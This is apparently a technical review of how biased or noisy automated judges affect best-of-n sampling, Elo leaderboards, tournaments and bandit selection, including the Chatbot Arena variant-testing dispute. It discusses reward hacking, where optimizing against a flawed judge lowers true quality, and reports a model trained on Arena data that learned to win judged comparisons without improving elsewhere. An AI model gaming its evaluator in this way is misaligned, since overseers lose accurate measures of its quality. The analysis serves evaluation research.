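Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Quality declined less with larger judges and with judges trained on more comparisons. The experiments used GPT-3 models and a reward model in place of people, so the fitted constants may not apply to human judgments or to current judges.

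The formula describes the curve without explaining it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive its shape from how quality varies along the judge's ranking. Raising n slightly makes answers near the top of the ranking more likely to win and all the others less likely. At n = 100, the dividing line is at about the top 1%. True quality rises if the answers that become more likely are better than those they replace, and falls if they are worse. With q(u) as the average true quality at position u, the two effects balance when

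∫₀¹ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The hacking threshold, as Khalaf and colleagues call it, is the n at which true quality stops rising and starts to fall. Beyond it, more samples raise the judge's score but lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves for true quality, depending on whether it rises or falls with the judge's score at each end of the ranking.

| True quality as selection gets stronger | Bottom of the ranking | Top of the ranking |
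|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Higher-scoring answers are better | Higher-scoring answers are better |
| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Higher-scoring answers are better | Higher-scoring answers are worse |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Higher-scoring answers are worse | Higher-scoring answers are better |
| Keeps falling | Higher-scoring answers are worse | Higher-scoring answers are worse |

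Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve of quality against n can't turn more than once for any bounded measure of quality. This is too general, because it is guaranteed only if quality changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking. As a counterexample, suppose the good answers are those the judge ranks between the median and the top 1%, plus those in the top 0.01%, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with 10, 10% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000. Few developers will draw 100,000 answers, but a turning point found by testing a small range of n may not be the only one.

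A simpler test works for small n. Yano and colleagues show that when every answer is either right or wrong, drawing two answers beats drawing one exactly when the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one more than half the time. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore establish that selection will help at first, but not that it will keep helping as n grows.

Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling before quality declines, without labelled answers. Their method fits two normal curves to the judge's scores and assumes that the one with the higher average represents the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the method estimates the number of samples at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring right one, and stops there. The assumption fails if the judge gives wrong answers higher scores on average, so the method is least reliable for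 the worst judges.

Whether a best n exists can also depend on how wrong the judge is. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a model in which each answer is a number and the judge favors answers close to a target, which may differ from the right answer. In this model, sampling more answers always reduces the error if the target is close enough to the right answer, but if the target is far off, the error falls and then rises as n grows.

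A simplified example shows why. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the model's answers are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One judge takes the right answer to be 1.2, and another takes it to be 2. Each judge picks the answer closest to the value it takes to be right. The table gives the average squared distance between the picked answer and 1.

| Answers drawn | Error with target 1.2 | Error with target 2 |
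|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Both judges reduce the error at first because they move the choice up from 0 towards the truth. With enough answers to choose from, the second judge picks one close to 2, which overshoots the truth. The first judge also overshoots, but by so little that getting closer to its target always reduces the error.

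Halder and Pehlevan compared these predictions with results from real models. When a weak Mistral 7B judge chose among Llama-3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, there was a best number of answers, as their theory predicts for a poor judge. They describe the agreement as qualitative. With a nearly ideal judge, the error fell almost steadily, but slowly. They estimate that it fell roughly as n^(−0.187) for Llama-3-8B, so halving the error takes about 40 times as many answers.

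### Softer selection

If the highest scores are unreliable, a developer can give them less weight by using soft best-of-n, which chooses candidate i with probability proportional to exp(Sᵢ/T), where Sᵢ is the candidate's score and T is the temperature. With scores of 9, 8 and 7 and T = 1, it picks the three candidates 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one makes all candidates about equally likely.

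Halder and Pehlevan found a best temperature both in their model and with the Mistral judge. When they gave that judge more detailed instructions, the best temperature fell, since a better judge can be trusted more. In their model, raising the temperature also widens the range of judges for which sampling more answers always helps.

Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit of soft selection with an artificial judge whose scores were correct except among the top 5% of answers, where better answers got lower scores. With 50 answers, best-of-n picks from that top 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 answers on, soft selection with the best temperature gave 10% more true quality than best-of-n with the same number of answers. This advantage disappears if n is chosen well. In tests with trained reward models, soft selection only matched the best result that best-of-n could reach with fewer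 answers. Both methods need some answers with trusted labels to choose the temperature or n.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. The judge was a physics simulator that predicted the result of each of 75 possible actions, and the researchers added errors to it. The table shows how often the robot finished its task safely. Without selection, it did so 43.8% of the time.

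| Error in the simulator | Ordinary best-of-75 | Soft selection at its best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Soft selection helped more against the two systematic errors than against the random one, as theory suggests. With independent, normally distributed noise, the top scorer is always the best choice on average, so soft selection can only hurt. But the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of 4 points has a margin of error of nearly 6 points if the attempts are independent. The researchers also picked the best of four temperatures using the same attempts that they report, so the winner's curse may inflate the gain. Soft selection with a faulty simulator even beat ordinary best-of-75 with an accurate one, which scored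 49.8%. Luck might explain that result, as might the simulator running only five control steps ahead, but correcting for the simulator's errors can't.

Pessimism is a more targeted approach that lowers an answer's score when the judge is likely to be unreliable on it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicted poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error, multiplied by a constant, from the score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512.

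| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the pessimism penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the two harder tests, the penalty helped by limiting the reward model's harmful influence, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best.

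In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, so the unusual format, rather than the mistake, may have caused the drop. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer. It also requires access to the reward model's internals, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface.

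Huang and colleagues, who proved the √n bound on the winner's error, had proposed a different form of pessimism that keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual distribution. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative. It stops quality from falling as n grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the judge is wrong about them.

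Regularised best-of-n also subtracts a penalty, but bases it on a simple property of the answer. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared several penalties using 128 answers per prompt, five reward models as judges and a sixth as the measure of true quality. They tuned the size of each penalty on 1,000 separate prompts. A penalty on answers unlike the other candidates won between 49.0% and 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n, depending on the judge. The 62.2% came from a judge whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with true quality. With that judge, picking an answer at random also beat best-of-n. With the most accurate judge, this penalty made no difference. A penalty on answers that the model was unlikely to write did much worse, winning as little as 13.9% of comparisons.

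The simplest penalty was a constant divided by the answer's length. Answers chosen with it won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons, and Ichihara and colleagues recommend it because it is effective and takes little compute. But the penalty shrinks as answers get longer, so it favours longer answers. If the reward model that measured true quality also favours length, some of the improvement could be length bias.

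## Elo leaderboards and knockout tournaments

Elo-style leaderboards and knockout tournaments both choose among candidates by having a judge compare them in pairs, but they differ in how much luck affects the result. Reducing luck leads to a better choice if the judge is fair, but it also gives any bias in the judge more influence over which candidate wins.

### From win rates to Elo points

A leaderboard's operator picks the Bradley-Terry strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, then rescales them so that odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points. With θ for a candidate's strength,

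rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × θ ≈ constant + 173.7 × θ

The constant is arbitrary because only differences between ratings affect the predictions. The Bradley-Terry formula in the first section converts a win rate of p into a lead of 173.7 × ln(p / (1 − p)) points.

| Win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 52% | 14 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 88% | 346 |

If two models are equally good but the judge picks one of them 55% of the time, the leaderboard will put that model 35 points ahead. Several of the biases in the second section were larger. The family bias that Awuni and colleagues measured equals a lead of about 47 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown equals a lead of 346.

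The fitted rating includes the whole bias. Apart from the arbitrary constant, θ = Q + B is the only set of strengths that predicts a biased judge's win rates exactly. As verdicts accumulate, each rating therefore approaches quality plus bias, and the two can't be separated using the verdicts alone. If the bias affects only some questions, the rating includes roughly its average effect. A model that wins 60% of the time against an equally good model on half the questions and 50% on the rest wins 55% overall, and again gains 35 points.

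More battles (the leaderboards' term for comparisons) reduce the noise in a rating but not the bias. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a rating after n battles as 347/√n points. The next table applies this formula to a model with a 35-point bias in its favour, treating its opponents' ratings as known.

| Battles | 95% margin of error | Chance that the interval includes the unbiased rating |
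|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 | 83% |
| 400 | ±34 | 48% |
| 1,000 | ±22 | 11% |
| 3,000 | ±12 | less than 0.1% |

The interval is wide enough to include the right answer most of the time with 100 battles, but almost never with 3,000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an automated judge compares each model with a fixed opponent. Gemini-2.5 won 79.0% of its comparisons under one judge and 49.1% under another, with reported margins of error of 2 and 2.5 points. The change of judge moved it from second place to eighth.

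A 35-point gap is large on current leaderboards. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, the top 15 models span 34 points, from Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 to Muse Spark 1.2 with 1,493. People cast the votes there, but if an automated judge with a 55% preference had compared models this close, it could have put the fifteenth-best model level with the best. Neighbouring models in the top 15 are at most 8 points apart, and a judge that picks one of two equal models 51.2% of the time creates a gap of that size.

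### Knockout tournaments

Suppose a knockout has many equally good entrants, and the judge favours half of them, perhaps because they come from its own model family. A favoured entrant wins 55% of its matches against the others. Let s be the favoured share of the entrants in some round, with the pairs drawn at random. Both entrants in a match are favoured with probability s², in which case a favoured one is sure to advance. The match is mixed with probability 2s(1 − s), and the favoured entrant then advances 55% of the time. The favoured share in the next round is therefore, on average,

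s′ = s² + 0.55 × 2s(1 − s) = s + 0.1 s(1 − s)

| Entrants | Rounds | Chance that the winner is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 57.5% |
| 32 | 5 | 62.3% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 73.3% |

Each round raises the odds of a favoured winner by about 11%. Reaching a 90% chance of a favoured winner would take 22 rounds and more than four million entrants. The bias doesn't lower the winner's quality here, because all the entrants are equally good, but with 1,024 entrants, a company whose models are in the half the judge doesn't favour wins only 27% of the time.

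A round robin, in which every entrant meets every other, is much worse for that company. With 1,024 entrants, it takes 523,776 matches, compared with 1,023 in the knockout. A favoured entrant wins 537 of its matches on average and an unfavoured one 486, while luck typically moves an entrant's total by only about 16, so a favoured entrant almost always comes first.

Using more verdicts per match in a knockout has a similar effect. Suppose the entrants are prompts, and a majority over 101 questions decides each match instead of a single question. If the verdicts are independent, a 55% preference on each question becomes an 84% chance of winning the match, and the favoured share reaches 99% after five rounds. The calculation doesn't apply to a match between two fixed answers, because the same judge mostly repeats its first verdict when asked about the same pair again.

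A judge's bias can lower the quality of the winner when one entrant is better than the rest. In the next example, eight entrants compete, and seven of them are equally good. An unbiased judge would prefer the best entrant to any one of the others 60% of the time, but the judge in this example is biased against it.

| Bias against the best entrant | Its win rate in each match | Chance of winning a knockout | Chance of winning a round robin with unlimited verdicts |
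|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22% | 100% |
| 35 points | 55% | 17% | 100% |
| 105 points | 45% | 9% | 0% |

The best entrant's true advantage is 70 points. With enough verdicts, it always wins a round robin if the judge's bias is smaller than that, and never wins if the bias is larger. In a knockout with one verdict per match, the best entrant usually loses even when the judge is fair, and its chances fall only gradually as the bias grows. Collecting more verdicts therefore helps when the bias is small compared with the gaps between candidates, but makes a wrong choice more likely when the bias is larger than those gaps.

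### A tournament in which ten models judge one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, ran a judge-run tournament on this exhaustive pattern. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard. The same ten models then judged the answers in pairs, giving 450,000 verdicts, enough for each judge to compare every pair of answers twice. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of ratings under the original Elo rule, which updates ratings after every match:

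new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K was 32.

The judges disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 158.5 points across a model's ten ratings. Some of the spread was noise, since one win over an equal opponent moves a rating by 16 points under this rule, but much of it came from the judges' different preferences. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher.

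Zhang and colleagues' correction uses the judge's own answer to the prompt as evidence of its preferences. For each match, a small neural network receives numerical summaries of the two competing answers and of the judge's answer. The network replaces the win or loss with a score between the two and sets how far the ratings move. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges, so it needs no human labels.

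This reduced the average standard deviation from 158.5 points to 64.8. On 100 new prompts with human ratings, the judges' average correlation with those ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten judges seems better off averaging them. All of these correlations are imprecise because there were only ten models to rank.

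Agreement between judges was a poor sign of accuracy. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with each other slightly more than they did under the full correction, but their correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.51, below where it had started. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most judges favour long answers, pulling the rest towards the average could reinforce that preference.

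### When the order is right but the distances are wrong

An automated judge can rank models in nearly the same order as people and still get the gaps between them badly wrong. Kargi and Salinas had eight judges compare answers from 55 models. Each judge decided about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles that people had already voted on. The judges' rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, but their ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. The judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low, which exaggerated the gaps.

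The researchers attribute the stretching mainly to leaderboards recording every verdict as a full win, which makes narrow preferences look as strong as clear ones. Their judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The answer with the higher average won, however small the margin. The judges agreed with people 85% of the time when the margin was more than 4 points, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was small.

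Kargi and Salinas replaced each win with a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × margin)), and used human votes on other models to choose β. The average error across the eight judges fell from 45.9 points to 17.9. The order of the models hardly changed, and correlations moved by at most about 0.01. The method therefore gives more accurate ratings but usually picks the same winner. It doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own model family.

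They also used split conformal prediction to calculate an error range for a new model that people haven't voted on. For each model with both human and judge ratings, the developer divides the gap between the two ratings by the standard error of the judge's rating, then finds the multiple that covers 90% of the models. The new model's range is its judge rating plus or minus that multiple of its own standard error. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this range allows for judge biases as large as those seen on earlier models.

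The resulting ranges were typically 132 to 261 points wide with ordinary wins and losses, and 74 to 143 with probabilities. Even 74 points is more than twice the span of Arena's current top 15, so the method can show roughly where a new model ranks but can't identify the leader. The 90% guarantee is also an average over models like those already tested, so a new model whose style the judge is particularly biased toward could fall outside its range more often.

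### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about noise and bias on an Elo leaderboard concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Its voters are people, so the dispute isn't evidence of how automated judges behave. But the statistics of picking the best of several tested models are the same whether people or automated judges compare them.

Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard. The site's rules let a company test several variants and publish only its favourite, which is best-of-n selection with voters as the judge.

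To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of their company Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. This gap could be due to chance. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena, which runs the site and gives the lower score as 1054, made the same point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

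Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

The paper also simulated the effect of testing many variants, but it reports two different results. In a summary box, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text and appendix, 20 variants raise it by about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, criticises a third version, in which 20 variants add 100 points.

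The 50-point figure fits the assumptions in the paper's appendix. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the appendix's formula gives 51 points for 20 variants. Replacing the formula's √(2 ln N) approximation with the exact expected maximum lowers the figure to 39 points. For 10 variants to add 100 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65, which is implausibly large for versions of one model.

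LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and mixed luck, which makes the winner's rating too high, with real differences between variants. It argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. In LMArena's own simulation, based on data from the site, luck alone added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain shrank to zero as new votes arrived.

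The expected-maximum formula broadly supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The expected maximum of 50 draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for this case, again because of the shortcut. For 27 identical variants, the overstatement is about 13 points, which is enough to gain several places in today's top 15 but far below 100 points.

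LMArena is also right that new votes remove this error. If the site pools new votes with the private ones, 3,000 new votes reduce the overstatement from 14 points to 7, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.4.

Real differences between variants account for most of the larger gains. In the appendix's example, ratings have a true spread of 20 points and noise of 6.3, so h, the share of the variance that isn't noise, is 91%. The highest-rated of 50 variants would score 47 points above the average, and about 4 of those points would come from luck.

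Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several anonymous variants before release and see the results privately. It deals with luck in those results by marking a tested model's score as preliminary after release, until enough new votes arrive. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates this label to September 2025.

The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, and a private test can end after as few as 1,000. At that point, the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 25 points. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many each company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy includes neither rule, though it does make testing depend on the system's capacity.

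### What new votes can't remove

In its argument, LMArena treats any lasting difference in votes as a difference in quality. But voters, like automated judges, may have systematic tastes, and new votes come from people with much the same tastes. Suppose the 20-point spread between the variants comes from independent differences in quality (standard deviation 12 points) and in how well each variant suits the voters' taste in style (standard deviation 16 points). The lead of the best of 50 variants then divides between quality and style in proportion to their variances.

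| Source of the lead | Standard deviation | Part of the winner's lead | Part left after unlimited new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 12 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Voters' taste in style | 16 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Noise | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0 |

Collecting new votes would remove about 4 points and leave the 27 points that come from style. The division between quality and style is invented, and nobody has published the equivalent figures for Meta's variants. The 27 points are an error if a company wants the most accurate answers, but not if it wants the answers people most enjoy reading.

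In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators of the Arena leaderboard said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model listed there was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Arena now requires companies that list a model just before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This stops companies from listing one version and releasing another, but they can still release the version that voters like best.

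Singh and colleagues found something similar with an automated judge. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the live site. That is a fair objection to the claim about people, but the experiment still suggests that a model can learn what wins comparisons decided by an automated judge without improving much elsewhere.

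### Style control

The site's operators try to separate style from substance by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method after users wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method works like AlpacaEval's length control. With x for the length of an answer, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(θᵢ − θⱼ) + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ)]))

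The coefficient γ measures how much voters favour length. In the first version, Arena also included the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists.

Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one wins 55% of the time only because it tends to write longer answers. The ordinary rating model puts it 35 Elo points ahead. If each AI model's answers vary in length, the extended rating model can use that variation to estimate how much length raises the chance of winning. It can then attribute the 35 points to length and rate the two AI models equally.

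Controlling for style changed the ranking, and it changed again when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji and for how positive an answer's tone was. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 model fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Length seems to have mattered much more than headers, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029. But LMArena notes that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers, in which case the correction would also remove some real differences in quality.

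The operators have had to adjust the method as the site changed. In August 2025 they found that style had different effects on answers from search tools, and returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while they studied the difference. In 2026 the site began turning some chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026. The bias towards the same company resembles an automated judge's preference for models from its own family. The same kind of term could correct for the judge's preference if the developer knows which candidates are related to the judge and has some trusted verdicts to compare with.

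Another approach is to rate each aspect of quality separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The researchers then gave each model a separate Elo rating for each aspect, such as factual accuracy. This significantly improved the evaluations by language models, especially on accuracy, but not those by crowd workers. A developer who cares most about accuracy can choose by that rating alone, although factual errors that the judge misses will still not count against a model.

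## Bandit methods for choosing checkpoints and prompts

Bandit methods use early verdicts to decide which candidates to judge next. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. Each candidate is an arm, and the judge's score is the payout. With an unbiased judge, this saves effort because clearly inferior candidates need few judgments. A biased judge skews both how the judgments are distributed among candidates and which candidate is finally chosen.

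### How a bandit divides the judging

Choosing one checkpoint or prompt is a best-arm identification problem, in which only the final pick counts. In the fixed-budget version, the developer collects a set number of judgments and picks the candidate with the best score. In the fixed-confidence version, the developer keeps collecting judgments until the chance of a wrong pick is below some limit, such as 5%.

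An upper-confidence-bound rule tracks each candidate's average score and margin of error, and chooses the candidate with the highest upper limit (average plus margin) for the judge to score next. A prompt at 70 ± 6 goes before one at 73 ± 2, because its true score could be as high as 76, compared with 75 for the other. A variant called LUCB chooses both the candidate with the highest average and the rival with the highest upper limit, and stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

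Successive halving is simpler. It divides the budget equally between rounds, has the judge score every remaining candidate on the same number of questions, and drops the lower-scoring half after each round. This suits checkpoints, which a developer can score in large batches.

### Successive halving on eight checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 9,600 judgments for eight checkpoints. Each round uses 3,200 of them, which allows 400 questions per checkpoint, then 800, then 1,600. If the noise in an average score is 4 points at 100 questions, as in the earlier examples, it is 2, 1.4 and 1 points in these rounds. The judge is fair to every checkpoint except C, which it overrates by 3 points. One possible run looks like this:

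| Checkpoint | True quality | Bias | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 0 | 73.5 | 73.1 | – |
| B | 73 | 0 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| C | 72 | +3 | 76.1 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| D | 71 | 0 | 71.8 | 70.3 | – |
| E | 70 | 0 | 71.2 | – | – |
| F | 69 | 0 | 67.5 | – | – |
| G | 68 | 0 | 69.4 | – | – |
| H | 67 | 0 | 66.0 | – | – |

The cut after round 1 correctly removes the four worst checkpoints, but the cut after round 2 removes A, the best checkpoint. C then beats B, with a selection loss of 2 points and an overstatement of 3.2.

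Bad luck put A behind B in round 2, but luck alone would not have eliminated it. With a fair judge, C would have scored 71.6 in that round, and A would have reached a final against B, which it would win 76% of the time. With the biased judge but no noise, A would have reached the final and lost to C by 74 to 75. Using more questions can therefore delay A's elimination but can't prevent it.

Successive halving never scores A again, so later evidence can't correct the mistake. An upper-confidence-bound rule keeps A in the pool and may return to it after an unlucky start. That helps against noise, but with enough judgments A's average still settles at 74 and C's at 75.

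### What adaptivity adds to the error

Concentrating judgments on the leaders makes the candidate the judge favors more likely to win, whether or not it is the better one. C would have outscored A 73% of the time if the developer had split the 9,600 judgments equally, compared with 76% in a final with 1,600 fresh questions each. With a fair judge, the same change would raise A's chance of outscoring C from 89% to 92%.

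As the budget grows, standard upper-confidence-bound rules spend a share of judgments that shrinks towards zero on all but the top scorer. Most of a large budget would therefore go to measuring C's inflated score more precisely. A fixed-confidence method would eventually select C with 95% confidence that it has the highest Q + B, not that it has the highest Q.

The cuts also make quality and bias negatively correlated among the surviving candidates, even if the two were independent at the start. A mediocre candidate needs a favourable bias to survive, while an excellent one can survive without it.

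To derive this, let V_Q, V_B and V_S be the variances of quality, bias and score before the cut, and assume that all are normal. Among candidates with exactly the same score, an extra point of quality goes with less bias, and the covariance is −V_Q × V_B / V_S. Survivors don't all have the same score, however, and those with higher scores tend to have more of both. This adds V_Q × V_B / V_S² times the variance of the survivors' scores. The total is

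covariance of Q and B among survivors = −(V_Q × V_B / V_S) × (1 − V_S after the cut / V_S before the cut)

Keeping only the top scorers reduces the variance of their scores, so the last factor is positive and the covariance is negative. The formula also holds for noisy scores if V_S includes the noise. The next table applies it to a large pool in which quality and bias have the same spread and the scores have no noise.

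| Candidates kept | Correlation of quality and bias | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| Top quarter | −0.61 | 0.44 |
| Top eighth | −0.69 | 0.39 |

Successive halving gives each remaining candidate the most evaluations in the last rounds, when the judge's scores are least informative about quality. But the cuts alone don't make the judge worse than chance. In this pool, a survivor that scores one point higher than another is still half a point better on average, the same as before any cuts.

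Adaptive judging distorts averages even when the judge is unbiased. Take the earlier example of two answers worth 7 that each score 6 or 8 at random. The developer judges each answer once, then judges the higher scorer again, choosing at random if they tie. A lucky 8 is often judged again, which tends to pull its average back towards 7, but an unlucky 6 often keeps its first score. Each answer's expected average is therefore 6.875, which is too low, although the higher of the two averages is still too high, at 7.375 in expectation. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, proved that many bandit methods produce this downward bias. A developer who wants to reconsider a dropped prompt should therefore score it again on fresh questions instead of relying on its old average.

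### Why judging alone can't guarantee the best choice

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* that no method can guarantee finding the best option from a judge's scores alone if the judge's bias can differ between options with no known limit. They extended the work in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) and later gave the same title to a revision of the original paper, so two different papers now share it.

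The proof needs only two options. The judge scores each answer 0 or 1, and each option gets each score half the time. For the first option, answers scored 0 are worth 0.2 and answers scored 1 are worth 1.0, so its true quality is 0.6. For the second, the values are 0 and 0.8, so its true quality is 0.4. In a second world, the two options are swapped. The judge's scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so a method picks option 1 with the same probability p in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, and at least one of these is 50% or more. This holds however many scores the method collects, even if it chooses adaptively which answers to score.

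The biases in this example are −0.1 and +0.1, so the loss of 0.2 from a wrong pick is exactly the 2b limit derived earlier. That limit also shows how a developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion. If every bias is known to be at most 0.1 in either direction and the noise has been averaged away, a leader ahead by more than 0.2 in the judge's scores must be better. But the judge's scores can't establish a limit on the biases.

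Ao and colleagues also report a simulation in which selection by judge alone was right 0% of the time. Their extended version attributes this to bias that differs by option, but the original paper gives all four options the same bias of 0.1. The options had true success rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Under the paper's formula, their average judge scores would be about 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.46, so picking the highest average would nearly always be right. Perhaps the 0% means that the method never certified a winner, which it can't do without audits. Either way, the figure doesn't estimate how often a biased judge picks the wrong option, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

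### Choosing which answers to audit

Ao and colleagues' method, PP-LUCB, combines cheap judge scores with audits, in which a person checks some of the answers. After seeing the judge's score S, the method audits the answer with some probability π. If Y is the auditor's score, and A is 1 for an audited answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate of an option's quality is

estimated quality = average of [S + (A/π) × (Y − S)]

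If an answer has a 10% chance of an audit, its score gets no correction nine times in ten. When an audit does happen, the observed correction, Y − S, is multiplied by ten. The average correction is therefore Y − S, which removes the judge's bias. LUCB then uses estimates based on the corrected scores, with margins of error that remain valid however often the developer checks the results.

Dividing by π matters because developers are usually more likely to audit some answers than others. Suppose a developer audits every answer that the judge scores above 0.5 and 10% of the rest. Ao and colleagues construct a case in which two options have true quality 0.5 and 0.625, but the plain averages of their audited answers approach 0.70 and 0.32. The worse option looks much better, and auditing more answers under the same policy makes the developer more certain to choose it.

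For a fixed number of audits, the estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size (root-mean-square) of Y − S among similar answers. If the squared error averages 0.25 for one type of question and 0.05 for another, the developer should audit the first type √5 (about 2.2) times as often. In a simulation of this case, targeting audits this way cut the cost by 21.2% when the error sizes were known in advance, but by only 7.8% when they had to be learned.

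In the papers, a judge's score costs 1 unit and an audit costs 20. In the main simulation, where the two best options differed by 0.1, targeted audits cost 809 units on average, compared with 1,552 for auditing a random 10% of answers. Auditing every answer cost 10,500. These costs seem too low for a choice made with the promised 95% confidence. Even if all 809 units had been spent on judge scores for the two best options, the method's margin of error on each average would have been about 0.11, too wide to separate options 0.1 apart. The comparison between audit policies may still be fair.

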